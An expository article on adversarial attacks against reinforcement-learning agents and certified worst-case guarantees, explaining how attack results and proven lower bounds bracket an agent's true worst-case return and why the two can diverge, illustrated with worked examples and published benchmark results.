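# Adversarial attacks and certified guarantees in robust reinforcement learning: why the two results can diverge

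## The agent, the adversary and the worst-case return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Agents have learned to play Atari games, chess and Go, to control robots and to drive vehicles. Most of them use a neural network to make decisions, and a small change in the network's input can greatly change its output. A small error in what the agent observes, whether from a faulty sensor or an attacker, can therefore make it act badly, and the effects of these bad actions accumulate over a long task.

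Robust reinforcement learning studies how much an agent can lose to harmful errors and how to limit the loss. An evaluator can attack the agent, searching for harmful errors and recording what the agent earns while they occur. Alternatively, the evaluator can prove that no permitted error pushes the agent's earnings below a certain figure. Both numbers are evidence about the agent's true worst case, but they are often far apart. Because the worst case depends on which errors are permitted, those errors must be defined first.

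### States, actions and returns

At each step t, the environment is in some state sₜ, such as the position and speed of a cart. The agent picks an action aₜ and receives a numerical reward rₜ, and the environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁. This setup is called a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the probability of each next state, p(s′|s, a), depends only on the current state and action.

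A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent turns an observation into an action. It may always give the same action for the same observation, or it may give each action a probability, written π(a|s). The return is the sum of the rewards over one run of the task, called an episode, and the number of steps in the episode is the horizon H. Many papers also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 100. Because both the environment and the policy can be random, the usual measure of a policy is its expected return, the average over infinitely many episodes.

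The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the value of a state as the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows π. It defines the Q-value of a state and an action, Q(s, a), as the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. A mistake lowers the expected return only slightly when the available actions have nearly equal Q-values, but it can lower it a lot when the Q-values differ widely, which makes such states good targets for an adversary.

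Many agents learn an estimate of Q and then take the action with the highest estimate for whatever they observe. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, point out that an accurate estimate on true states gives no guarantee about the action the agent selects when it observes a slightly altered state.

### The state-adversarial decision process

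*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formulates the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), and much later work has kept this formulation. The SA-MDP adds to an ordinary Markov decision process an adversary and a set B(s) of the false observations the adversary may substitute when the true state is s.

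1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The adversary sees s and picks an observation ŝ from B(s).
3. The agent sees only ŝ and picks an action a according to π(a|ŝ).
4. The agent receives the reward for taking a in s, and the next state follows p(s′|s, a).

The false observation enters only at the third line. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that locates itself by GPS. An error in the reading does not move the car, but the car plans its route from the wrong location and may drive into a wall. The adversary can do harm only by changing the agent's action, so it has no effect in any state where the policy would act identically on every observation in B(s).

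This model differs from two similar, older ones. In a partially observable MDP, the agent also sees its state imperfectly, but the probabilities of each observation stay fixed. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that such a model cannot express an attack because the distribution of observations would then depend on the adversary's strategy. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state and the environment's dynamics vary in the worst way, which suits a robot whose limbs turn out heavier than expected but not one with a bad camera.

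*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists four places where an attacker can interfere: the environment's state, the agent's observation, the action before it reaches the environment, and the reward before it reaches the agent. Most work that compares attacks with proofs concerns the observation.

### How much the adversary may change

If B(s) contained every state, the adversary could show the agent anything and the problem would be trivial. Researchers therefore limit the size of the change, which they measure with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single number. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The choice of norm matters because the same change can have very different sizes under each. For example, shifting every pixel of an 84 by 84 image by 0.01 produces a change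 with an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of 0.84.

The limit itself, the perturbation budget, comes in several forms. The commonest is a budget per step, written ε: at every step the observation may lie anywhere within distance ε of the truth, and a large change now does not use up anything for later. Venkatesh and colleagues use this form with the ℓ∞ norm. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead set a budget B for the whole episode. They string the changes of all the steps together into one long vector and require its ℓ2 norm to stay below B, so that

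√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_H‖²) ≤ B,

where δₜ is the change at step t. The adversary may spend this budget evenly or all at once. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, do the same for a whole family of norms. A third form counts occasions: *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) limits the adversary to a number of steps far smaller than the length of the episode.

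The threat model specifies the adversary's budget, what it may alter and when, and what it knows. The adversary usually knows more than the agent. In the set-up of Venkatesh and colleagues, it always knows the true state, which the agent does not, and their strongest attackers also know the agent's Q-values. This advantage is deliberate, since a policy that withstands a well-informed adversary also withstands an ignorant one with the same budget.

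### An adversary that plans and reacts

An attack on an image classifier targets a single decision, whereas an adversary in reinforcement learning tries to lower the agent's total return. Steps that look harmless can still lead to a low return.

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) illustrates this with a two-step example. The state is a single number that starts at 1, the next state is s + a plus zero-mean noise, the reward is s + a, and the policy's action equals whatever it observes. If the two observation errors are e₀ and e₁, the expected return is 6 + 3e₀ + e₁. The first error counts three times as much as the second because it affects the first reward, the second state and the second action. An adversary that could introduce only one error, of at most 0.5, could reduce the expected return by 1.5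 at the first step but only 0.5 at the second.

The damage an attack does can depend on how it distributes its budget over time. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the Atari game Pong, where a wrong move matters much more when the ball is close to the paddle than when it is flying away. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) compares two attacks on an agent's actions, rather than its observations, in a lunar-landing simulation. One attack spread its total budget evenly over five steps, while the other looked ahead and allocated the same budget where it would lower rewards most. At a total budget of 3, only the look-ahead attack lowered the agent's rewards. At 5, the even attack had a visible effect and the look-ahead attack had a severe one.

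An adversary that plans ahead can defeat an agent even when the agent has no neural network to exploit. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that uses an exact table of optimal actions to cross a grid towards a target worth +1, past traps worth −1 each. The adversary can only report a neighbouring cell in place of the agent's true one. The best adversary leads the agent into a trap repeatedly, and the agent never reaches the target.

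Kumar and colleagues also let the adversary react, so each change can depend on all the states, actions and observations so far. In a random environment, this makes the adversary stronger than any list of changes fixed in advance, because it can wait until the episode develops in its favor. A worst case that covered only fixed lists would therefore be too optimistic.

### The worst-case return

All the pieces are now in place for a definition. Write J(π, ν) for the expected return when policy π runs against adversary ν. The worst-case return is

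V* = the minimum of J(π, ν) over every adversary ν that the threat model allows.

(If no single adversary attains the minimum, V* is the greatest lower bound, and nothing below changes.) V* describes a fixed policy, not the best policy that someone could have trained. Searching for the best policy raises a problem that defining V* does not, because there may be no policy that does best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved this in 2020 for policies without memory, and Kaplowitz and colleagues have since extended the result to policies with memory.

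A high clean return, which is the return with no adversary, does not imply a high V*. In a three-state example with γ = 0.99, Zhang and colleagues compare two policies against an adversary that can show the policy any state in place of the true one. The policy that is optimal without an adversary has a clean return of 100 but a V* of 0, because the adversary can always show it a state that makes it choose the wrong action. A policy that ignores its observation and chooses its action by coin toss has a return of 50 with or without the adversary.

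For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is itself an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's "action" is the false observation, its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and the agent is simply part of its environment. With a budget per step and a policy without memory, the worst-case value of each state then satisfies a recursion that Zhang and colleagues derive:

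V*(s) = the minimum, over ŝ in B(s), of the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′),

where R(s, a, s′) is the reward, the action a comes from π(a|ŝ) and the next state s′ from p(s′|s, a). Only the policy receives the false ŝ; the reward and the dynamics receive the true s. Anyone who starts from an arbitrary guess for V* and applies the right-hand side repeatedly will converge on the answer, because each pass shrinks the error by at least a factor of γ. The recursion also implies that the worst adversary needs neither randomness nor memory. It needs more if the threat model or the agent is more complicated. Under a whole-episode budget the adversary has to keep track of what it has left to spend, and against an agent that remembers past observations, and so might notice a pattern in the lies, it has to keep track of what the agent has seen.

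In a small problem, one can compute V* exactly. McMahan and colleagues show that when the environment and the policy are both finite, the computing time grows only polynomially with their size. But the recursion requires an exact minimum over B(s) at every state. When the state is an image, or a dozen continuous joint angles and speeds, no table can hold all the states, and the minimum depends on a neural network whose output can rise and fall many times within B(s). The remaining option is to bound V* from above and below.

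### Two results and two gaps

The upper side comes from attacks. Any particular adversary ν within the threat model is one of those over which the minimum runs, so J(π, ν) cannot be lower than V*. The lower side comes from proofs. A certified lower bound L is a number for which someone has proved J(π, ν) ≥ L for every allowed ν. If that holds for every adversary it holds for the worst one, so L cannot be higher than V*. Together,

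certified lower bound ≤ V* ≤ expected reward under attack.

In the example of Yang and colleagues, the policy gets returns of 5.9 and 5.1 against two arbitrary adversaries. The worst adversary, e₀ = e₁ = −0.5, reduces the return to 4. Their proof method also gives a lower bound of 4, which is exact because the problem has only two steps and simple dynamics.

The ordering depends on conditions that are easy to break in practice. Both results must concern the same policy. Kumar and colleagues, for example, certify an agent that adds random noise to its own observations, which is a different policy from the same network without the noise. Both must use the same threat model, including the norm and how the budget applies over time. Both must also refer to the same quantity. Li and colleagues certify a measure that penalises variable returns as well as low ones, and a bound on that measure is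 not a bound on the mean return. Even when these conditions hold, an evaluator runs an attack for a limited number of episodes, and the average over those episodes can fall below V* by chance even though the expected value cannot. Some certificates also rely on sampling and hold only with a stated confidence.

Where the conditions hold, the distance between the two results splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

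reward under attack − certified lower bound = (reward under attack − V*) + (V* − certified lower bound).

The first part is the attack gap, the harm that the attack did not find. It can be large for mundane reasons. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, warn that evaluators who try only a few attacker configurations can overestimate a policy's robustness. The second part is the certificate gap, the robustness that the policy has but the proof does not establish. At the extreme, the bound is vacuous because it is no higher than the lowest return the environment allows, which needs no proof.

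### A ten-step example

A slightly longer example, still small enough to solve by hand, shows all of these quantities at once. The state s is a single number that starts at 0, and an action a changes it to s + a. To bring the state back to zero, the policy sets a = −(observation). The adversary may shift each observation by at most 0.5 in either direction. The reward at each step is max(0, 1 − |next state|), so the agent earns 1 for landing on zero and less the further away it lands. There are 10 steps and no discounting.

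Suppose the state is s and the observation is s + e, where e is the error. The policy plays −(s + e), so the next state is s − (s + e) = −e. This state depends only on the latest error, and the reward is 1 − |e|.

| Observation error at each step | Distance of the next state from zero | Reward per step | Return over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Uniformly random between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 on average | 0.75 on average | 7.5 on average |
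| 0.5 in either direction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The clean return is 10. No allowed error can make a reward smaller than 0.5, and an error of 0.5 at every step makes every reward exactly 0.5, so V* = 5. The adversary gains nothing by planning ahead here, because each step erases the effect of the one before. This property is unusual and makes V* easy to find.

The middle row is the result of a poor attack. Random noise is a common baseline. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes uniform noise between −ε and ε alongside its real attacks, to test whether unstructured error is enough to cause harm. In the ten-step example, noise leaves an attack gap of 7.5 − 5 = 2.5, so it misses half of the possible damage. Running more episodes would not close this gap. The return of a single noisy episode varies around 7.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.46,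 so the average over a hundred episodes is already within about 0.1 of 7.5. If a proof method returned a lower bound of 3, the bound would be valid, with a certificate gap of 2. A bound of 0 would also be valid, but vacuous, since no reward in this environment is negative.

The numbers also depend on the threat model, even when the policy and the environment stay the same. If the adversary can shift the observation by 0.5 on only five of the ten steps, the worst case is 7.5, the same figure that earlier indicated a weak attack. If the 0.5 is instead an ℓ2 budget for the whole episode, the adversary's best strategy is to spread it evenly, about 0.16 per step, and V* rises to about 8.4.

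Here the algebra supplies V*. For a neural network that controls a simulated robot, V* is unknown, so the evaluator can't tell how far the attack result and the certified bound each are from it. Suppose the return is 7.5 under attack and the certified bound is 1, on the same ten-point scale. V* could be 7.4, in which case the attack was nearly perfect and the proof missed almost all of the policy's robustness. It could also be 1.1, in which case the policy is fragile and the attack missed nearly all of the harm. Yang and colleagues met this ambiguity with their own robot controllers. The gap between the reward under one attack and their certified bound grew as the horizon lengthened, and they offered two possible explanations: the attack was too weak to reveal the worst case, or the error in the bound accumulated with each step.

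## Reward under attack: how it is measured and what it can miss

The reward under attack is the upper of the two results. To measure it, an evaluator freezes the trained policy, runs it in its environment (nearly always a simulator), and uses an algorithm to pick a false observation at every step, within the budget. The evaluator adds up the reward for each episode and averages the totals over many episodes. Every attack gives an upper limit on V*, so the lowest average is the most informative.

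Zhang and colleagues ran 50 episodes per attack in their 2021 study, and Andam and colleagues ran 1,000. One of the 2021 results is an average reward of 2,908 with a standard deviation of 1,136, which gives a standard error of about 160. Differences between attacks are much larger, often in the thousands. But an evaluator who tries hundreds of attackers and reports the lowest average is selecting partly for a strong attacker and partly for episodes that happened to go badly for the agent. Rerunning the winning attacker on fresh episodes removes this bias.

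The kind of average also matters. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which is the mean of the middle half of the episodes. It is steadier than the ordinary mean, but it can differ from the expected return, and V* is an expected return. One of their agents has an interquartile mean of 401 and a standard deviation of 2,097. If five in six episodes had returns near 400 and the sixth had a return near 6,000, the standard deviation would be about the same, but the ordinary mean would be about 1,330.

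### Attacks on one decision at a time

The cheapest attacks treat each step as a separate problem. Suppose that an agent with a handful of possible actions would choose a* in the true state s. The attacker looks for an observation within the budget that makes a* score badly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) starts from a loss L that grows as the network becomes less inclined to choose a*. The gradient of L tells the attacker, for every number in the observation, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. FGSM then shifts each number by the full budget in the harmful direction:

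ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛL).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) would find the best possible change if the network were linear within the permitted range. Because it isn't, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and clipping the result if it leaves that range. PGD usually finds changes that FGSM misses, but it can get stuck at a change that no small adjustment improves.

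Such attacks can reduce an undefended agent's score to the minimum. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran ten-step PGD against a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that estimates a Q-value for each action and takes the action with the highest. The attack could change each pixel by at most 3 of 255 brightness levels. The agent's score fell from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum, in Pong, and from 34 to 0 in the road-crossing game Freeway. When an attack reaches the lowest return that the environment allows, the attack gap is zero, so finding V* requires no stronger attack or proof.

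Agents with a defence are harder to judge. The training of two such agents, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, discourages changes in the network's output when the observation changes slightly. In the game BankHeist, Liang and colleagues found that PGD lowered their scores only slightly, from 1,245 to 1,176 for SA-DQN and from 1,178 to 1,176 for RADIAL-DQN. A learned attack called PA-AD, with the same budget, lowered them to 489 and 508.

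Maximal action difference (MAD), which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, adapts the one-decision approach to robots. A robot's policy outputs joint torques, so there is no single correct action to displace. MAD instead looks for the observation that changes the policy's output most:

maximise D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)) over ŝ in B(s),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a policy that adds normally distributed noise of fixed size to a mean action, D is half the sum of the squared shifts in the mean, each divided by the variance of the noise.

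The optimiser can fail even on this narrow problem. The difference is at its minimum, zero, at the true observation, so the gradient there is also zero and gives no direction. The attacker therefore has to start with a random perturbation. Andam and colleagues found a bug in widely copied code that solves the same problem as part of a defence. The bug made the steps tiny whenever the budget was small, so the search hardly left its starting point. They also found that a single pass of power iteration estimated the maximum better than ten passes of the usual search method.

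A bigger limitation is that MAD contains no information about rewards. A small change of action may do far more damage than a large one. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with two policies that both lead an agent home safely when there is no attack. One route passes close to a bomb, where a very small deviation is enough to end the walk. The two policies may be equally hard to push off course, but their worst-case returns are very different.

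### Harm that arrives later

Attacks that consider only the current step can miss almost all of the possible damage. Suppose an agent can choose among three actions at its first step, and a false observation can make it take either of the wrong ones. No later action affects the reward.

| First action | Reward now | Reward later | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stumble | −1 | 10 | 9 |
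| Wrong door | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an adversary can send an agent through the wrong door, which reduces its reward to 0 out of a possible 10. The worst-case reward, V*, is then 0. An attack that minimises the reward at the current step only makes the agent stumble, so the evaluator reports 9 out of 10 and the policy looks robust. The attack gap, which is the difference between the reported reward and V*, is 9. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack would pick the wrong door only if that action also differed most from the correct one.

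An attacker who knew the Q-values of the three actions (10, 9 and 0) would correctly steer the agent to the action worth 0. But Q-values can also mislead an attacker, because they measure what the agent earns if nobody interferes after the present step. If the agent could walk back out of the wrong door at the second step without losing any reward, unless another false observation kept it there, the Q-values would be 10, 9 and 10. An attack that minimises Q would then make the agent stumble again, for a return of 9, although V* would still be 0. To find the worst case, the attacker must send the agent through the wrong door, which looks harmless from its Q-value, and then keep it there with a second false observation.

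*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar situation in space rather than time. A severe disturbance may do no lasting harm in open ground, where neighbouring positions have similar futures, but the same disturbance can make it almost impossible to cross a narrow bridge. An attacker with a per-step budget should therefore try to steer the agent towards the bridge.

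### Robust SARSA

Many agents that learn a policy also learn a critic, a second network that estimates future reward, to guide their training. An early attack used the critic's gradients, but it was weak. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it reduced the return of a simulated running robot from 7,117 to 5,761, while random noise reduced it to 5,486. A critic learns from the actions the agent takes, so it can be badly wrong about the unusual actions an attacker wants to cause.

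Robust SARSA (RS), also from the 2020 work of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, trains a new critic for the purpose.

1. The attacker runs the frozen agent without interference and records each state, action, reward, next state and next action. (The initials of these five items give SARSA its name.)
2. The attacker fits a network so that Q(s, a) is close to r + γQ(s′, a′). An extra term in the loss keeps Q from changing abruptly when the action changes slightly, which makes it more trustworthy near the recorded actions.
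3. At each step of the attack, a gradient search finds the observation ŝ in B(s) that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)).

RS evaluates Q at the true state and gives the false observation only to the policy, as in the state-adversarial process. Unlike MAD, it therefore accounts for delayed harm and would find the wrong door in the original example. It could still miss harm that needs several false observations in a row, because its Q-values come from an agent that was not under attack.

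### The adversary as a reinforcement learner

SA-RL, the attack that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, removes this restriction by training the adversary with reinforcement learning. This is possible because finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. A large penalty for any ŝ outside B(s) keeps the adversary within its budget.

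Under mild conditions, this problem has an optimal solution, which is the worst adversary, and the agent's return against it is V*. The adversary can plan for later harm as well as immediate harm, and it does not have to assume that its attacks will stop after the current step. In theory, then, the optimal solution to SA-RL gives the agent's exact worst-case return.

In practice the adversary is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a change, which the program adds to the state and clips to fit the budget. Zhang and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. They put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing the result, because a network of limited size may be unable to represent the best adversary, and training may not find it even if the network can represent it.

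Training the adversary might fail for several reasons. PPO learns from what the adversary has already tried, and a long sequence of false observations that is rewarded only when complete provides little feedback along the way. The adversary must also choose one output for every number in the observation, which means 111 outputs for the simulated four-legged robot Ant and thousands for an Atari image. Discounting can also give later harm too little weight. With γ = 0.99, harm 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of what it would count for now. The adversary also needs a memory when it attacks agents that have one, so Zhang and colleagues gave it a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step.

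The method nevertheless caused much more harm than earlier ones. The table gives average returns from experiments on two robots that earn reward by moving forward. The attacks could change each reading by at most 0.15 per step. SA-PPO is a defended agent, trained with a penalty on the same difference in actions that MAD maximises.

| Attack | HalfCheetah, no defence | Ant, no defence | Ant, SA-PPO |
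|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,117 | 5,687 | 4,292 |
| Random noise | 5,486 | 5,261 | 4,986 |
| Agent's own critic | 5,761 | 4,934 | 4,805 |
| MAD | 1,836 | 1,759 | 4,662 |
| Robust SARSA | 489 | 268 | 3,412 |
| SA-RL | −660 | −872 | 2,511 |

Against the undefended robots, RS brought the return close to zero by making them stop moving, and SA-RL did more damage by making them run backwards. In the last column, SA-PPO earned slightly more under MAD than with no attack, so an evaluator who stopped at MAD would have found no weakness. But SA-RL cut SA-PPO's return by about two fifths.

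SA-RL also needs no access to the agent's weights, only the ability to run the agent many times. An older attack called Snooping needs even less access. The attacker watches the agent, trains an imitation of it, attacks the imitation with MAD and shows the resulting observations to the real agent. The undefended HalfCheetah agent earned a reward of 1,637 under this attack, against 1,836 under MAD with full access to the agent, so keeping the weights secret offers little protection.

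The same experiments suggest that SA-RL did not always find the worst adversary. Zhang and colleagues tested 28 agents, training 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries against each and reporting the strongest. For five of the agents, RS produced a lower return even though it had only 30 settings to choose from. One was a HalfCheetah agent that averaged 2,709 under SA-RL and 2,170 under RS. No attack within the threat model can lower the return more than the optimal adversary, so SA-RL must have missed that adversary in each of these cases, unless the average over 50 episodes was misleading. Four of the five agents had trained against SA-RL adversaries, so they may have learned to resist that kind of attacker better than others.

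Zhang and colleagues wrote of this evaluation that "the strongest adversary determines the true robustness of an agent". That is true of the strongest possible adversary, but the reward measured under the strongest adversary found is only an upper limit on the agent's worst-case reward.

### Choosing the harmful action first

PA-AD (policy adversarial actor-director) makes the adversary's task smaller and divides it in two. A false observation can do harm only through the action it causes, so the adversary may as well choose the action directly.

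1. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning with the agent's reward reversed, picks the action â that it wants the agent to take.
2. An "actor", which needs no training, uses a gradient step such as FGSM to look for an observation in B(s) that brings π(ŝ) as close as possible to â.

For Ant, the director chooses eight torques instead of 111 sensor readings. For an Atari game, it chooses among a few joystick moves instead of altering thousands of pixels. If the agent's policy is deterministic and the actor always succeeds, choosing actions instead of observations doesn't weaken the adversary, because the director can choose any action that the worst adversary could cause. But the actor's single gradient step may fail to produce the chosen action even when some permitted observation would. The actor also requires the gradients of the agent's network, while SA-RL does not.

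The BankHeist scores above suggest that the smaller task helps on Atari images, but PA-AD is not always the strongest attack. Against the undefended BankHeist agent, Liang and colleagues recorded an average reward of 102 under PA-AD and 0 under PGD. The attacks appear here in order of how much each one takes into account, which often differs from their order in measured results.

### 2,328 attackers for one agent

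RS, SA-RL and PA-AD all involve training a network, and the outcome depends on settings such as the learning rate. If the settings are poorly suited to the agent, the attacker learns little and the agent looks robust. Liang and colleagues warned in 2022 that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning may not converge to the strongest attack, which makes the robustness estimate too optimistic. Andam and colleagues measured how serious this problem is.

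The researchers trained six defended agents and attacked each with PA-AD under 432 different settings. For each agent, they listed the strongest 5% of settings, about 22. They compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on either, and found little overlap. An evaluator who tunes an attack against one defence and reuses the settings on another is therefore likely to miss the strongest attacks on the second. Sorting the 432 results for each agent also showed that some agents did well on average but collapsed against a small share of the attackers, so the choice of summary statistic could change which agent ranked first.

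Testing more attackers reduces the chance of missing one that makes the agent collapse. Suppose that one setting in a hundred produces such an attacker. An evaluator who tries 30 settings at random has a 74% chance of missing every one that does. With 200 settings, the chance is still 13%.

For their main experiment, Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers per agent: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with RS. They say earlier work usually used 30 to 200. The ranges they list give 776 combinations of settings, each trained with three random seeds. The table shows some of the results for the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Each attack column gives the lowest result from any attacker of that type.

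| Robot and defence | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| HalfCheetah, RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 |
| Hopper, PA-ATLA | 3,106 | 615 | 772 | 856 |
| Walker2d, SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| Walker2d, PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Walker2d, Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

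SA-ATLA alternates between training the agent and training an SA-RL adversary, and PA-ATLA does the same with a PA-AD adversary. SA-Reg is SA-PPO's penalty on changes of action, and Advis is the researchers' own method. The agent with the highest return before an attack often does not have the highest return during it. On HalfCheetah, RADIAL had a lower return than WocaR-RL and SA-ATLA before the attack, but lost almost none of it during the attack.

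The full results cover 18 combinations of robot and defence. RS was the strongest attack in ten of them, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one. This is unexpected in theory, because RS is the only one of the three that ignores future attacks. It also had the fewest attackers. The most likely explanation is that fitting Q-values for a fixed agent is an easier learning problem than training a new policy to defeat it.

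No single type of attacker would have been enough. With only RS attackers, Andam and colleagues would have overestimated reward under attack by up to about 1,030, on Walker2d with Advis. With only SA-RL attackers, they would have overestimated it by up to about 3,080, on Walker2d with PA-ATLA. None of the 600 SA-RL attackers reduced that agent's reward below 4,701, but an RS attacker reduced it to 1,624. The true errors may be larger, because V* may be lower than anything the 2,328 attackers found.

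The evaluation takes a lot of computation. A companion study by the same researchers, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), reports that evaluating one agent on one robot took 935 CPU-hours for PA-AD, 275 for SA-RL and 172 for RS. The total of 1,382 CPU-hours is about 58 days on a single processor. For the six defences in the main experiment, this comes to 8,292 CPU-hours per robot, not counting the attacks the researchers used to choose each defence's settings. Training one defended agent took between one and five hours of wall-clock time.

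An evaluator with less computing power can still do reasonably well. Andam and colleagues tested random batches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 RS settings against the PA-ATLA agents. None of the batches beat the full grid, but the larger ones came close. RS accounts for only an eighth of the total computation. A few dozen random RS settings, with tuning repeated for each agent, seems a sensible minimum, with SA-RL added where computing power allows.

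### Why WocaR-RL collapsed on HalfCheetah

The most striking result in the table is WocaR-RL on HalfCheetah, where reward fell from 5,666 to −89. WocaR-RL, introduced by Liang and colleagues, trains an extra critic to estimate the agent's return under the worst attack, and encourages actions with high estimates. In their own experiments on four robots, including HalfCheetah, the PPO version of WocaR-RL often had the highest return under attack. On the Walker robot, it earned 20% more under the strongest attack than PA-ATLA, the best earlier method. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) later tested a range of defended agents on Walker and Hopper in *Breaking the Barrier*. Among those that used no added noise, WocaR-RL kept the most reward under the strongest of four attacks.

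The agent that collapsed in the evaluation with 2,328 attackers was not the one that Liang and colleagues tested, so comparing the two results does not show that the earlier evaluations used too few attackers.

The most important difference is in the training loss. One of the original method's three parts is a penalty on changes of action, weighted towards the states where a mistake does the most harm. Andam and colleagues wanted to measure each method's contribution, so they left out this kind of penalty everywhere except in SA-Reg. In the companion study they put it back. On HalfCheetah, the lowest return under attack rose from −89 to 4,397, while the return without an attack fell from 5,666 to 4,786. On Walker2d, the lowest return under attack rose from 185 to 4,444. Both versions faced the same 2,328-attacker test, so most of the collapse came from the missing penalty.

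Andam and colleagues also rewrote the code and used version 5 of the robot environments, whereas the older code runs on version 2. They trained every method for 2 million steps, while Liang and colleagues trained WocaR-RL for half as many steps as some of its competitors on this robot. The original code used a perturbation of 0.01 for every robot to compute which actions an adversary could cause, whereas the new code gradually raises the perturbation to the full budget, which is 0.15 for HalfCheetah. Andam and colleagues also report that the original code omits the state weighting described in the original paper.

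The −89 is a sound upper limit on V* for one policy, but it does not show how far the 2022 evaluation was from the worst case of a different policy. Measuring that gap would require running the larger set of attackers against the original agents, which is awkward because the saved copies work only with the old code and simulator. The low overlap between the strongest settings, which the researchers measured within a single experiment, is better evidence for using many attackers.

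### Attacks that ignore the defence

An attack can also fail because it targets something other than the policy the agent runs. Smoothed agents are the clearest example. A smoothed agent makes many copies of its observation, adds different random noise to each, runs its base network on every copy and takes the most common action. This procedure makes a mathematical guarantee possible and also interferes with ordinary attacks.

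Standard PGD computes its gradient at an observation without noise, which is an input that the base network never receives in operation. The change that it finds may fool the network at that one point and have little effect once the agent adds noise. Sun and colleagues noted in 2024 that earlier work had evaluated smoothed DQN agents in exactly this way. Their alternative, the Smoothed Attack, adds noise to the observation before computing the gradient. It then looks for the change Δ, within the budget, that minimises

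log [ exp Q(s + noise + Δ, a*) / Σₐ exp Q(s + noise + Δ, a) ],

where a* is the action that the smoothed agent would choose without an attack. The fraction turns the Q-values into something like a probability of choosing a*. (In their agent, a second network removes some of the noise before the Q-values are computed, and the attack includes that network too.) The same change works for PA-AD, whose gradient step can use noisy observations in the same way.

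They tested both versions of both attacks on smoothed agents in three Atari games, with a budget of 0.05 per pixel.

| Game | No attack | PGD | PGD with noise | PA-AD | PA-AD with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Freeway, the agent looked nearly immune under ordinary PGD, but PGD with noise in its gradient cut the score by four fifths. Running ordinary PA-AD as well would have exposed the problem, since it reduced the score to 19.8. Accounting for the noise mattered more on this game than planning ahead, which only PA-AD does. When both attacks accounted for the noise, PGD was stronger.

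The effect is not universal. In Pong, the difference was about one point. For smoothed PPO agents that control robots, Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between attacks with and without noise, and they used the versions without noise. They had observed that PPO agents tolerate random noise better than DQN agents. This may explain the result, because if noise barely changes what the network does, a gradient computed without it is still a good guide for the attack.

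The improved attack's objective uses one sample of noise, but the agent chooses its action by a vote over many, so an attacker who averaged the gradient over many samples might do better. On RoadRunner, a stronger attack could not lower the score further, because scores cannot go below 0, so the worst case for that agent and budget is 0. On Freeway, V* could be 6 or 0, and the evaluator could not determine which from another failed attack.

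## Certificates for single decisions

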